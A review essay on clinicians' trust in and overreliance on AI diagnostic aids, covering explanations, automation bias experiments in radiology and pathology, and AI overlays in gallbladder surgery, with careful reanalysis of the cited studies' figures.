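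Clinicians trusted the AI's answer less when it gave a top probability below 90% than when it gave no probability, by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. They also agreed with it less and took longer, which is how a useful warning should work. A probability of 90% or more raised trust by 0.10 points, which was not statistically significant, although the abstract calls the increase substantial.

The accuracy results are hard to use. Rezaeian and colleagues report that high confidence lowered accuracy significantly, by 1.5 percentage points (p = 0.020), and attribute this to overreliance. They also report that low confidence lowered it by 8.7 points, but list that fall as not significant (p = 0.675). For both results to be correct, the first estimate would have to be about thirty times as precise as the second, although they come from the same people doing the same task. Two of the numbers were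 probably swapped. If it was the p-values, high confidence had no detectable effect on accuracy, and if it was the percentages, high confidence lowered accuracy by 8.7 points rather than 1.5. Either way, the analysis did not separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, so it could not show overreliance directly.

The extra information did not change how mentally demanding clinicians found the task. Their stress rose by 0.39 points on a five-point scale when the tumour outline appeared, though tiredness could have contributed because the order was fixed.

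### Language models that show their working

Unlike a heat map, a written explanation can give reasons. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases in one of four ways. One group had no AI. GPT-4 gave the other three groups a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI and by 7.2 points over the plain diagnosis.

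When the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study gave the same answer as the model 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain diagnosis. These figures do not support the study's conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. With the ranked list, radiologists matched the model's wrong first choice 80.0% of the time, even though a list of alternatives is supposed to keep doctors open to other diagnoses.

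The gain from step-by-step reasoning may have come partly from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. Reasoning still had an advantage when the analysis adjusted for whether the model was right. But the advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which the model was either right in every format or wrong in every format. They point out that this removed the cases where the model's help mattered most.

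Newer systems can also show evidence from outside the model. An *agentic* system is a language model that uses tools, such as a literature search or a clinical calculator, while it works on a problem. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians assessed answers to 315 cases that included medical images. The answers came from OpenAI's o3 with tools, o3 without tools, and the older GPT-4o. The physicians preferred the agentic system's visible reasoning in 265 cases. Only 110 of its answers were right, so its answer was wrong in at least 155 of the cases where they preferred its reasoning.

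The physicians also ranked the three final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. Yan and colleagues define overreliance as ranking a wrong answer first, and aversion as ranking a right answer second or third. For the agentic system, they report overreliance of 23.9% (49 of about 205 wrong answers) and aversion of 4.6% (5 of about 110 right answers). The physicians ranked the agentic system's answer first 154 times, and it was wrong in 49 of those cases, or 32%.

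However, rankings are a poor measure of reliance. A physician has to rank one answer first even if all three are wrong. If two are right, one of them has to be ranked second or lower, which counts as aversion even if the physician would have used it. This could explain much of the 52.9% aversion reported for the version without tools, since its answers were often ranked against similar ones from the agentic version. The experiment had only three physicians and used models that newer ones have since overtaken, so it is better evidence of what makes an answer appealing than of how often doctors act on a wrong one.

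### Why explanations miss errors

An explanation can help a surgeon tell right answers from wrong ones only if it looks different in the two cases. Suppose a model is right on 880 of 1,000 brain scans, and its heat map falls on the tumour for 90% of the right answers (792 scans) and 80% of the wrong ones (96 scans). A surgeon who sees the map on the tumour can then be 89% sure that the answer is right (792 out of 888), hardly more than the 88% without the map. If the map fell on the tumour for only 20% of the wrong answers, an answer would have a 97% chance of being right when the map was on the tumour and a less than 50% chance when it was elsewhere.

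Heat maps for tumour grading are probably closer to the first case, because a model can use the right part of the image and still get the grade wrong. The neurosurgeons rated how well each map matched their own judgement, from 0 to 10. One map for a correct answer scored 3.1 on average, while one for a wrong answer scored 4.1. One surgeon could not work out why a map had coloured one part of a tumour and not another, and said, "I don't know, it's just confusing." Others wanted to know what the highlighted feature was and why it indicated a particular grade.

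Explanations can also misrepresent the model's computation. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, warns that different post hoc methods can produce different explanations. But a more faithful explanation may not help clinicians tell good advice from bad. Jin and colleagues compared 16 ways of making heat maps and chose the one that best reflected their model's decisions, and it still did not help surgeons find the errors.

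For an explanation to help, clinicians also have to read it at the right moment. GPT-4's step-by-step answers averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for its plain diagnoses, so they take about half a minute longer to read per case. When physicians in the agentic experiment rejected the system's working, the most common reason was that it kept returning to the same points, which also made it slow to read. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, recorded where 19 intensive care physicians looked during simulated cases. The physicians looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they paid no more attention to the explanations beside the unsafe ones.

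One remedy is to show a brief explanation first and make more detail available. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study of an early-warning tool for heart failure, clinicians preferred a quick SHAP display by default, with more detail for complicated cases. The Florida doctors liked a similar arrangement. It saves time, but clinicians have to know when to look further, and the neurosurgeons were less inclined to look when they and the AI agreed.

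### Errors that an explanation can expose

Explanations are more useful when they contain a fact the clinician can check. In one case from the agentic experiment, a woman had a very fast heartbeat and poorly controlled asthma. The model without tools recommended adenosine, the standard first treatment. The agentic system searched for guidelines, found that adenosine could severely narrow her airways, and recommended verapamil instead. A physician could confirm the asthma and the guideline in a minute or two, faster than working out the answer from scratch.

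Input errors are similar. If a calculator's explanation attributes most of a patient's risk to a creatinine of 900, and the laboratory result was 90, the surgeon can see the mistake without understanding the model. The explanation might also reveal that a patient is unlike those in the training data. A very high creatinine is expected in a patient on long-term dialysis and does not mean that the kidneys have suddenly failed. A surgeon who sees it listed as the largest contributor to such a patient's risk would have good reason to ask whether the developers included dialysis patients in the training data.

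Explanations can also show that an aid does not suit the decision. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* notes that, in SHAP analyses, time on a ventilator and urine output during surgery were among the main contributors to predicted death or kidney injury after heart operations. Surgeons don't know these values before operating, so a model that depends on them cannot help them decide whether to operate.

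As with the racial disparity in the trauma tree, researchers are often the ones who find such problems. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted death in intensive care partly from whether a priest had visited. The association was real, but it would change with hospital routine or the patient's religion. Researchers used heat maps and other methods to show that some models for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays had also learned shortcuts unrelated to the disease. A busy doctor reading a single X-ray might have dismissed the same clue as a quirk.

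*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of the field, found that explanations often increased clinicians' trust in highly effective systems and reduced it in error-prone ones. But clinicians often could not reliably tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and explanations sometimes made them more likely to accept wrong ones. A poor system gives clinicians many chances to notice its errors, so it is easier to recognise than the wrong answers of a good system. This difference may help to explain the mixed results across medicine.

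The quality of the evidence is another reason for caution. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it reviewed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. The study it considered most rigorous found that one type of explanation was clearly better for understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, its 118 participants were not medical experts, and none of those outcomes shows whether a person can spot a wrong answer.

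### Validation data, limits and known failures

Some writers think surgeons need to know when a model fails more than they need to know how it works. Leivaditis and colleagues propose that, for high-stakes uses, the surgeon should at least know what the model is for, which patients it was developed and tested on, its main inputs and the exact outcome it predicts. The surgeon should also know how uncertain its predictions are, how it is known to fail, which groups it works poorly for, and whether the current patient falls outside the population it was tested on. They would require more of this knowledge for decisions that are harder to reverse.

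For POTTER, such a summary would list the missing blood gases and scan results, and the weaker performance in very old patients, which a path through the tree does not show. *From Algorithm to Bedside* gives clinicians a similar checklist of seven questions, including whether the developers studied patients like theirs and what happens when the model is wrong.

The proposal builds on London's case for proven accuracy. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes the opposing view that people cannot reasonably entrust their health to decisions whose basis nobody can examine. The Florida surgeons who asked about missing and outdated data wanted something between proof of accuracy and a full explanation. They needed to know which data had gone into the figure more than how the model had combined them.

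Learning a model's limits in advance also has a practical advantage in an emergency, because the surgeon doesn't have to divide their attention to read an explanation of one patient's result while that patient is waiting.

The neurosurgeons' experience gives the proposal some support. Their average trust in the AI rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10 when they saw its test results, and was 6.6 after they had used it with the heat maps. The performance data evidently persuaded them more than the explanations did. But they had already seen those data when they changed eight correct answers to wrong ones. A surgeon who knows that a model is right 88% of the time still does not know which of its answers are wrong. Some of the neurosurgeons asked for the model's confidence in each prediction and for details of its training data.

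Specific warnings might help more than an overall figure. A surgeon who knew that a model often mistook a certain kind of low-grade tumour for glioblastoma would have reason to doubt it on those scans. Leivaditis and colleagues have not yet tested their proposal in practice. A trial could compare three groups of surgeons, given a list of known failures, heat maps or both, by counting how often each group rejected wrong advice and kept right advice.

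A surgeon could not tell from a list of known failures, even a complete one, that somebody had entered the wrong creatinine that evening. The aid would still have to show the values it had used.

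## How automation bias arises and how often it causes errors

In the brain-tumour experiment, neurosurgeons who knew the AI's test results still gave up eight correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. Psychologists had described the same kind of mistake among pilots in the 1990s, as computers took over much of the cockpit monitoring.

### From the cockpit to the clinic

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term automation bias in 1996. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes Mosier's later work, which defines it as using an automated cue as a shortcut instead of looking carefully for information. The definition covers omission and commission errors.

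In a flight simulator study reported in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave professional pilots a false warning of an engine fire. Pilots shut the engine down even though their other instruments showed it running normally. In 1999, Skitka and colleagues reported an experiment in which students did a simulated flying task with or without an automated aid. Both groups had the same instruments. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it and the researchers had told them the instruments were always right.

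*Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease, quotes Skitka and colleagues' explanation of automation bias, which is that automated cues seem to make people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about the information they have.

In a 2010 review of this research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey linked automation bias to *complacency*, which means monitoring an automated system too little, and argued that both depend on where people direct their attention. Complacency appeared when several tasks competed for attention. Experts were prone to both, and simple practice or instructions did not eliminate them. Most experiments with clinicians give them one case at a time and no other tasks, unlike the work of an on-call surgeon with three sick patients.

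### How wrong advice gets through

Suppose a surgeon sees a man at night with a blocked small bowel. Many blockages clear without an operation, but a stretch of bowel that has lost its blood supply can die within hours. The man is in more pain than the surgeon would expect, and the surgeon is inclined to operate. Then software that analyzes the man's CT scan reports that the bowel's blood supply is probably normal.

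The report becomes an *anchor*, a piece of information that pulls later judgements towards it. The surgeon now puts the pain down to a late dose of morphine. Without the report, they would have examined the abdomen again after an hour and repeated the blood test for lactate, but they stop looking because they already have an answer. By morning the bowel is dead. This is a commission error even though the surgeon did nothing overnight, because the wrong advice supported waiting.

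An omission error can occur when software gives no advice. Suppose ward software monitors patients for deterioration after bowel surgery and sounds an alert when the heart rate passes 110. One patient's heart rate has crept up from 80 to 105, and her abdomen has become more tender. The surgeon takes the lack of an alert as reassurance, doesn't examine her, and finds a leak where the bowel was rejoined a day late. Anyone reviewing the case will find no wrong recommendation in the notes, so they may never connect the delay with the software.

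People become less likely to check an aid after it has given good results. An aid that is wrong in one case out of 50 has a 36% chance of making no mistakes in a surgeon's first 50 cases (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). A surgeon who checked all 50 would have spent that time without finding an error. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people supervised an automated engine monitor while doing two other flying tasks. They caught 33% of its failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, they caught nearly all of the failures.

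*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that users are also more likely to defer to a system when its output is hard to check. This suggests that surgeons are more likely to defer to a risk estimate than to an overlay, which they can compare with the tissue.

### How researchers count it

A wrong final answer does not prove automation bias, because the clinician might have made the same mistake alone. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of heart tracings in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, the mistake led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or thin the blood. The harm is clearer than in most experiments because these were real patients, but the figures do not show how many of those clinicians would have misread the tracing without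 the computer.

Researchers therefore count the cases in which a person is right without the aid but wrong after wrong advice, which Barone and colleagues call overreliance. They can ask for the unaided answer just before they show the advice, as they did with the neurosurgeons, but any reluctance to change an answer just given would make the bias look smaller. Or they can have the same person judge the same case twice, some weeks apart, once with the aid and once without. The two answers may then differ for reasons unrelated to the aid, because people often disagree with their own earlier readings.

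For numerical advice, such as a risk estimate, researchers can measure how far the person moves towards it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a surgeon first puts the risk of death at 10%, the calculator gives 30%, and the surgeon settles on 20%, the weight given to the calculator's advice is (20 − 10)/(30 − 10) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the surgeon ignored the calculator, and 1 means they adopted its figure. A weight of 0.5 can be reasonable, because when two equally good judges work independently, the average of their estimates is usually better than either one. The problem arises when people give bad advice the same weight as good advice.

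### Forty clinicians and 200 knees

One of the fullest counts of errors from automation bias comes from orthopaedics. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to read MRI scans of 200 knees and decide whether the anterior cruciate ligament, which steadies the joint, had ruptured. Nine were specialists in sports medicine, 16 were training in it, and 15 were fully trained orthopaedic doctors who worked in other areas. They saw each patient's history as well as the scan but did not have to decide on treatment.

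Every clinician read all 200 scans both with and without the AI, 14 days apart, and the researchers randomised which came first. The AI gave a diagnosis and a confidence level. Before starting, the clinicians saw examples of its mistakes and were warned not to depend on it, especially when its confidence was low.

Their average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. Per 1,000 readings, that is about 128 errors without the AI and 36 with it. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the remaining errors (132 of 290), or 16 to 17 per 1,000 readings. The published percentages give a fuller breakdown:

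| Clinician's answers, per 1,000 readings | AI right (909) | AI wrong (91) |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone, right with AI | 799 | 53 |
| Wrong alone, right with AI | 104 | 8 |
| Right alone, wrong with AI | 3 | 17 |
| Wrong alone, wrong with AI | 3 | 13 |

The AI was right in about 91% of readings, so clinicians who used it did better than either the AI alone or clinicians without it. It corrected clinicians about six times as often as it misled them.

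The 45.5% is a share of the errors that remained, and it is high partly because the AI had prevented most of the others. If the AI had prevented every error except the 17 in which people followed wrong advice, the share would have been 100%, with fewer mistakes overall. A more useful figure for a surgeon is how often people followed wrong advice when they would have been right alone. This happened in 17 of 70 readings, or 24%.

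Even this is probably an overestimate. In eight readings per 1,000, the clinician was wrong alone but right with the AI, although the AI's answer was wrong. The AI's wrong answers are unlikely to have caused these corrections, so they suggest that clinicians' answers varied from one reading to the next. The same variation would have turned some right answers into wrong ones, and the count includes all of those as automation bias. In the 91 readings per 1,000 where the AI was wrong, clinicians were right in 70 alone and in 61 with the AI. Wrong advice therefore led to a net loss of about nine correct answers per 1,000 readings, rather than 17.

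Wang and colleagues interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all denied that the AI had misled them. One said its mistakes were obvious. Yet the AI misled the clinicians most often when it showed a confidence of only 25%, even though the researchers had warned them about such cases.

With the AI, average reading time fell from 14.0 to 9.4 seconds per scan, and from 16.1 to 8.9 seconds among the non-specialists. This is consistent with people stopping their search early, but a useful aid should also make reading faster, and the non-specialists' accuracy rose from 79.0% to 95.5% with the AI.

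Wang and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the software withheld its least helpful answers. They used a statistical model to find the range of outputs where the AI was more likely to mislead than to correct, which covered 16 of the 200 scans. Withholding the AI's diagnosis on those scans would have cut misleading events by 41.7%, from 132 to 77, and lost only 3.2% of the corrections. Total errors would have fallen by 8.6%, from about 36 to 33 per 1,000 readings.

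No clinician tried this arrangement. The researchers replaced the aided answers on the 16 scans with the same people's unaided ones, so the AI could not mislead anyone on those scans. They also chose the range using the same readings they tested it on, which tends to make the result look better than it is. The estimated fall in errors was larger for the specialists (12.1%) than for the non-specialists (5.2%). That fits a later simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, in which withholding advice helped when the person was more accurate than the model but not when the model was more accurate.

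### False alarms on mammograms and brain scans

An earlier experiment, published by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, produced far larger effects. In it, 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

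| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so the gaps combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. Neighbouring categories can also be hard to tell apart, which makes it easy to accept someone else's choice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats simulated reading experiments like this one as signals that need further testing. It also reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when an AI missed a cancer, which is some evidence for omission errors, although most of the experiments test wrong advice rather than the absence of advice.

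In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists examine 20 brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. Each radiologist read every scan with and without commercial AI software, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the software had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel.

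The AI's false alarms affected the three least experienced radiologists, all residents with a year or less in neuroradiology. Without the AI, they rated 19 of 30 harmless spots as certainly not an aneurysm. When the AI marked these spots, they gave that rating to only 7. The three moderately experienced radiologists went from 18 to 14, a change that could be chance, and the three most experienced stayed at 19. Some of the residents' ratings changed only from "certainly not" to "likely not", which is hardly an error. But the residents also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the spots instead of 9.

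The same residents gained the most from the software, finding 69% of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with it. Radiologists at every level read faster with it. The most experienced saved 36 seconds per scan without becoming more suspicious of the harmless spots, so faster reading does not always mean worse checking.

Two of the radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up a finding the AI had marked, even if they doubted it, because of the legal consequences of being wrong. A simple count of changed answers would include this as automation bias, even though the radiologists did not trust the finding. Many also assumed the makers had designed the software to miss very little, and worried little about aneurysms it might overlook. The experiment could not show whether they were mistaken, because the researchers had selected scans for the software's correct findings and false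 alarms, not for aneurysms it had missed.

False alarms would be common in ordinary use. About 2% of people have an aneurysm. If software detected 95% of aneurysms and wrongly flagged 10% of healthy people, 1,000 scans would produce 19 correct alarms and 98 false ones. A doctor who followed up every alarm would send many healthy people for more tests, some of which involve threading a catheter through the arteries to the brain.

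### Fluent text that contains errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 of them worked through six invented cases and could consult answers from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) if they wished. One group got answers without errors, while the other got answers in which the researchers had inserted errors serious enough to matter to a patient.

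About 70% of the doctors chose to look at the answers, and the group given faulty answers scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Training in AI and the freedom to ignore it were evidently not enough to protect them. It is hard to say how much harm the errors did, because no group worked without the model. Doctors with faulty advice may have done worse than they would have alone, or they may only have missed the help that the others got. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but the researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the result depends less on the model's quality than on how doctors read its answers.

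The closest evidence from surgeons comes from the test in which they revised their ratings after seeing experts' answers, reported in *Blinded two-phase evaluation of large language models in complex cardiac surgery* (Leon, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Five senior surgeons judged each of the models' answers on ten yes-or-no criteria, and lowered about three times as many ratings as they raised. On the five most important criteria, which included patient safety and whether the answer contained invented facts, 10.16% of ratings went from favourable to unfavourable and 3.68% went the other way. Ratings of whether the model had understood the scenario hardly changed, so the surgeons were better at judging a model's understanding of the case than at seeing where its plan was unsafe.

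Leon and colleagues call this overacceptance and compare it to automation bias, and Leivaditis and colleagues describe it as the same mechanism that Wang and colleagues found. But the two studies measured different things. The cardiac surgeons never said how they would treat the patient, so nobody can tell whether a model changed a right decision into a wrong one. The reference answers may also have anchored the surgeons' judgments, because three respected colleagues had written them. The surgeons also agreed little with each other, scoring 0.08 before they saw the reference answers and 0.13 afterwards, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

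### What time pressure does

Many writers assume that emergencies make automation bias worse. Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, state that time pressure and the apparent precision of a probability with two decimal places amplify it in surgery, but they cite no experiment. *Cognitive Tunneling in Obstetrics and Gynecology* argues that a clinician who fixes on an AI recommendation may suppress doubts they would otherwise have had. Both arguments are plausible but need testing.

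Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested time pressure directly, with pathology staff instead of surgeons. Twenty-eight participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of cancerous cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the level that one kind of genetic test requires.

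Of 560 estimates made with the AI, 38 (7%) changed from right to wrong in line with its advice, and 29 changed from wrong to right. On this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good, although on average it brought estimates closer to the true percentage. The 7% rate is higher than the 1.7% in the knee study largely because this AI was worse, with high accuracy on only about half of the images. Some of the 38 errors were probably ordinary variation, because everyone worked alone first and with the AI second, and a change from 26% to 24% could count as an error.

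These reversals were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. The wrong estimates missed the truth by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes the bias more severe, but with only 19 estimates in each group and a wide spread in both, the difference could easily be chance.

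There is better evidence that people relied on the AI more under the countdown. The average weight of advice, calculated with a version of the formula that ignores direction, rose from 0.48 to 0.54, which is unlikely to be chance. The change is still small. For the surgeon who starts at 10% when the calculator gives 30%, it would move the final estimate by about one percentage point.

Research on other kinds of work is divided on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which it did and another in which people relied on automation less. A surgeon short of time at night might do either, accepting a calculator's figure unchecked or never opening the calculator.

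A ten-second timer also doesn't reproduce an emergency well, because the pathologists had no deteriorating patient, no interruptions and no second case waiting. Parasuraman's work suggests that competing tasks may matter more than time pressure, but none of these clinical experiments included them. None compared tired clinicians with rested ones either, so the claim that a tired surgeon is more prone to automation bias rests on general research on fatigue and attention.

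### Inexperience and unfamiliar work

The evidence on inexperience is stronger. The aneurysm and mammography studies both found the largest effects in the least experienced readers. In the pathology study, people with more years of practice gave the AI's estimates less weight. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports the same tendency among junior trainees and non-specialists.

The knee study suggests that familiarity with the task matters more than seniority. The AI misled the specialists an average of 1.6 times per 200 scans, the trainees in sports medicine 3.1 times, and the orthopaedic doctors from other areas 4.5 times, even though the doctors from other areas had five to ten years' experience after residency and the trainees had one to three. A breast or vascular surgeon who covers emergency bowel operations while on call is in a similar position to the doctors from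 other areas.

The people the AI misled most also had the most to gain from it. It corrected each of them about 36 times, eight times as often as it misled them, so taking it away would have left them with far more errors. The specialists averaged 4.4 corrections and 1.6 misleading events.

Some researchers have found little or no automation bias among experts. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared studies of people using AI to analyse data, in medicine and elsewhere. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine had recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. In others, the participants knew the field but did a task outside their work. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts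 did the kind of task they do at work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias.

Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in earlier studies came from participants who had no reason to check. This is a fair criticism of laboratory work, and it is consistent with the finding that false alarms did not sway the most experienced aneurysm readers. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the AI misled the specialists in the knee study 14 times in total, even though they were reading the kind of scan they read every week. The pilots who shut down a working engine in a simulator were also professionals.

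The comparison is further complicated because most of the studies that found bias asked people to predict the future from incomplete data. Ziadeh and Knoche note that such tasks are harder, which may increase reliance. Clinicians can reread a scan, but they can do little to check a prediction until the outcome is known. Risk calculators for emergency surgery make this kind of prediction. An on-call vascular surgeon who consults one about a perforated colon is outside their usual work, and will not learn whether the estimate was sound until long after deciding to operate.

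## What AI image guidance does to surgeons' judgement during an operation

A surgeon can check an overlay against the tissue only if the structure is visible and the surgeon would recognise it unaided. In gallbladder removal, neither is certain, because fat hides the small duct the surgeon must cut and the larger one that must stay intact.

### How software learns to colour tissue

Most overlays start with surgeons outlining structures on still images. For their alert-zone system, Sonoda and colleagues took 5 to 25 frames from each of 73 videos of gallbladder removal, excluding any spoiled by blur, mist or water droplets. Two surgeons outlined the zone and the gallbladder surface, and an expert checked the outlines. The team trained a neural network on these labelled frames. Such a network estimates how likely each pixel is to belong to each labelled structure, and training adjusts its settings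 until its estimates match the surgeons' outlines as closely as possible. During an operation, the software repeats the calculation on every new frame and colours the pixels accordingly.

Developers usually measure the match by *intersection over union*, the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose an expert and the software each outline 100 square millimetres, and 82 overlap. Together they cover 118, so the score is 82/118, or about 0.7. Sonoda and colleagues' system scored 0.70 for the alert zone and 0.74 for the gallbladder surface. Another common measure, the *Dice score*, divides twice the shared area by the sum of the two areas, which gives 0.82 for the outlines in the example.

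Surgeons differ in how they outline the same anatomy. *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery* (Khan, Valetopoulou and colleagues, 2024) compared surgeons' outlines of the sella, the bony hollow that holds the pituitary gland. The Dice score, which measures overlap, was 0.85 between two consultants and 0.76 for trainees. An AI model that perfectly matched one surgeon's outline would therefore partly be reproducing that surgeon's habits.

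The labels for hidden structures are informed guesses. The surgeons who labelled images for Sonoda and colleagues could not see where the gallbladder meets its duct before dissection, so they used images from later in the same operation to help place that part of the boundary. The network learns to make a similar inference from the surface of the tissue, and it can be badly wrong when a patient's anatomy differs from the anatomy in the training videos.

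### Landmarks, safe zones and the critical view of safety

The gallbladder empties through the cystic duct into the main bile duct, which carries bile to the bowel. The surgeon has to cut the cystic duct and a small artery. Both lie in the *hepatocystic triangle*, a cramped area between the gallbladder, the main duct and the underside of the liver.

Some systems mark landmarks that help surgeons orient themselves, such as Rouvière's sulcus, a groove in the liver. International guidelines advise surgeons to stay on the gallbladder's side of an imaginary line from this groove to the base of one of the liver's segments.

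GoNoGoNet marks safe and dangerous zones for dissection. According to *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, its developers took 10 frames from each of 290 videos from American and European hospitals. Three surgeons marked the safe and dangerous areas, and a fourth reviewed their work. *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* (Corallino, Balla and colleagues, 2025) defines the "Go" zone as the part of the triangle near the gallbladder's lower edge, where dissection is unlikely to cause a major bile duct injury. The "No-Go" zone is the deeper part of the triangle and the tissue around the main duct. The software leaves everything else uncoloured.

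On 25 further videos labelled by other expert surgeons, GoNoGoNet classified 92% of the pixels correctly for the Go zone. This figure overstates its performance because most of any picture is outside the zone. If the Go zone filled a tenth of the screen, software that never marked it would be 90% accurate. GoNoGoNet found 52% of the area the experts considered safe, so a surgeon who relied on it would be too cautious. It found 80% of the No-Go area, which left a fifth of the dangerous tissue without a warning colour.

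Researchers later ran GoNoGoNet on recordings of 11 operations in which the bile duct was injured and 11 in which it was not. Cosma and colleagues report that surgeons' instruments touched tissue outside the Go zone more often in the operations with injuries. However, the contacts that caused the injuries occurred in No-Go areas, uncoloured areas and even Go areas, which the overlay would have marked as safe.

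The *critical view of safety* is a check surgeons make before cutting anything. They clear the triangle of fat and fibrous tissue, separate the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, and confirm that only two structures enter the gallbladder. Surgeons often believe they have achieved this view when they have not. Sonoda and colleagues cite a study in which operation notes recorded it in 72% of cases, but reviewers who watched the videos found it in 35.2%.

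Software can also judge the view. In a test during 40 planned operations, one system confirmed it in 33 of the 34 cases where surgeons said they had achieved it and in none of the six where they said they had not. Six cases are very few, and a system that wrongly confirmed the view in four out of ten such cases would still get all six right about 5% of the time. Surgeons' own reports are also a doubtful standard to test the system against, given what the video reviewers found.

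### What a camera cannot show

Software that analyses the video has no information about a duct that is out of the picture or completely hidden. Uncoloured tissue may contain no duct, or it may contain one the network has missed. The two look the same on the screen, so a surgeon who takes a lack of colour to mean that no duct is there risks an omission error.

Some surgeons use a fluorescent dye that makes the bile ducts glow under a special camera, and developers have trained software on these images too. Cosma and colleagues describe a detector that found the main bile duct in 465 of the 468 short clips that showed it, and also reported it in 25 of the 31 that did not. Its overall accuracy was 94%, but a surgeon could have learned almost nothing from it about whether the duct was in view.

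In *Surgment* (2024), which describes a tool for teaching surgery from videos, one surgeon said, "I don't need the AI to tell me that it's the liver." Another wanted it to predict the parts of structures hidden by fat, which is the task overlays do least dependably. In *Impact of AI system on recognition for anatomical landmarks*, Endo, Tokuyasu and colleagues (2023) used software that marks where the ducts probably run beneath the surface. Its Dice score was 0.53 for the main bile duct and 0.21 for the cystic duct.

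### Whether surgeons recognise more

Endo and colleagues tested how this display affected four surgeons who had each done fewer than 50 gallbladder removals and four certified experts. Each participant watched 20 short videos from other hospitals. After each video, they drew the two ducts, then watched it again with the software's marks and could change their drawing.

Beginners and experts changed 43 of 160 drawings (27%). Four outside surgeons judged that 30 of the changes were safer, 12 were unimportant and one was more dangerous. A beginner made the more dangerous change, moving the edge of the main duct away from the gallbladder. Beginners and experts did not differ significantly in how many of their changes were judged safer.

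A change counted as safer if it moved the main duct's edge towards the gallbladder, because this would lead a surgeon who trusted the new line to cut further from the duct. By that standard, an overlay that always drew the duct too close to the gallbladder would score well. No participants rewatched the videos without the marks, so some may have changed their drawings simply because they had another look.

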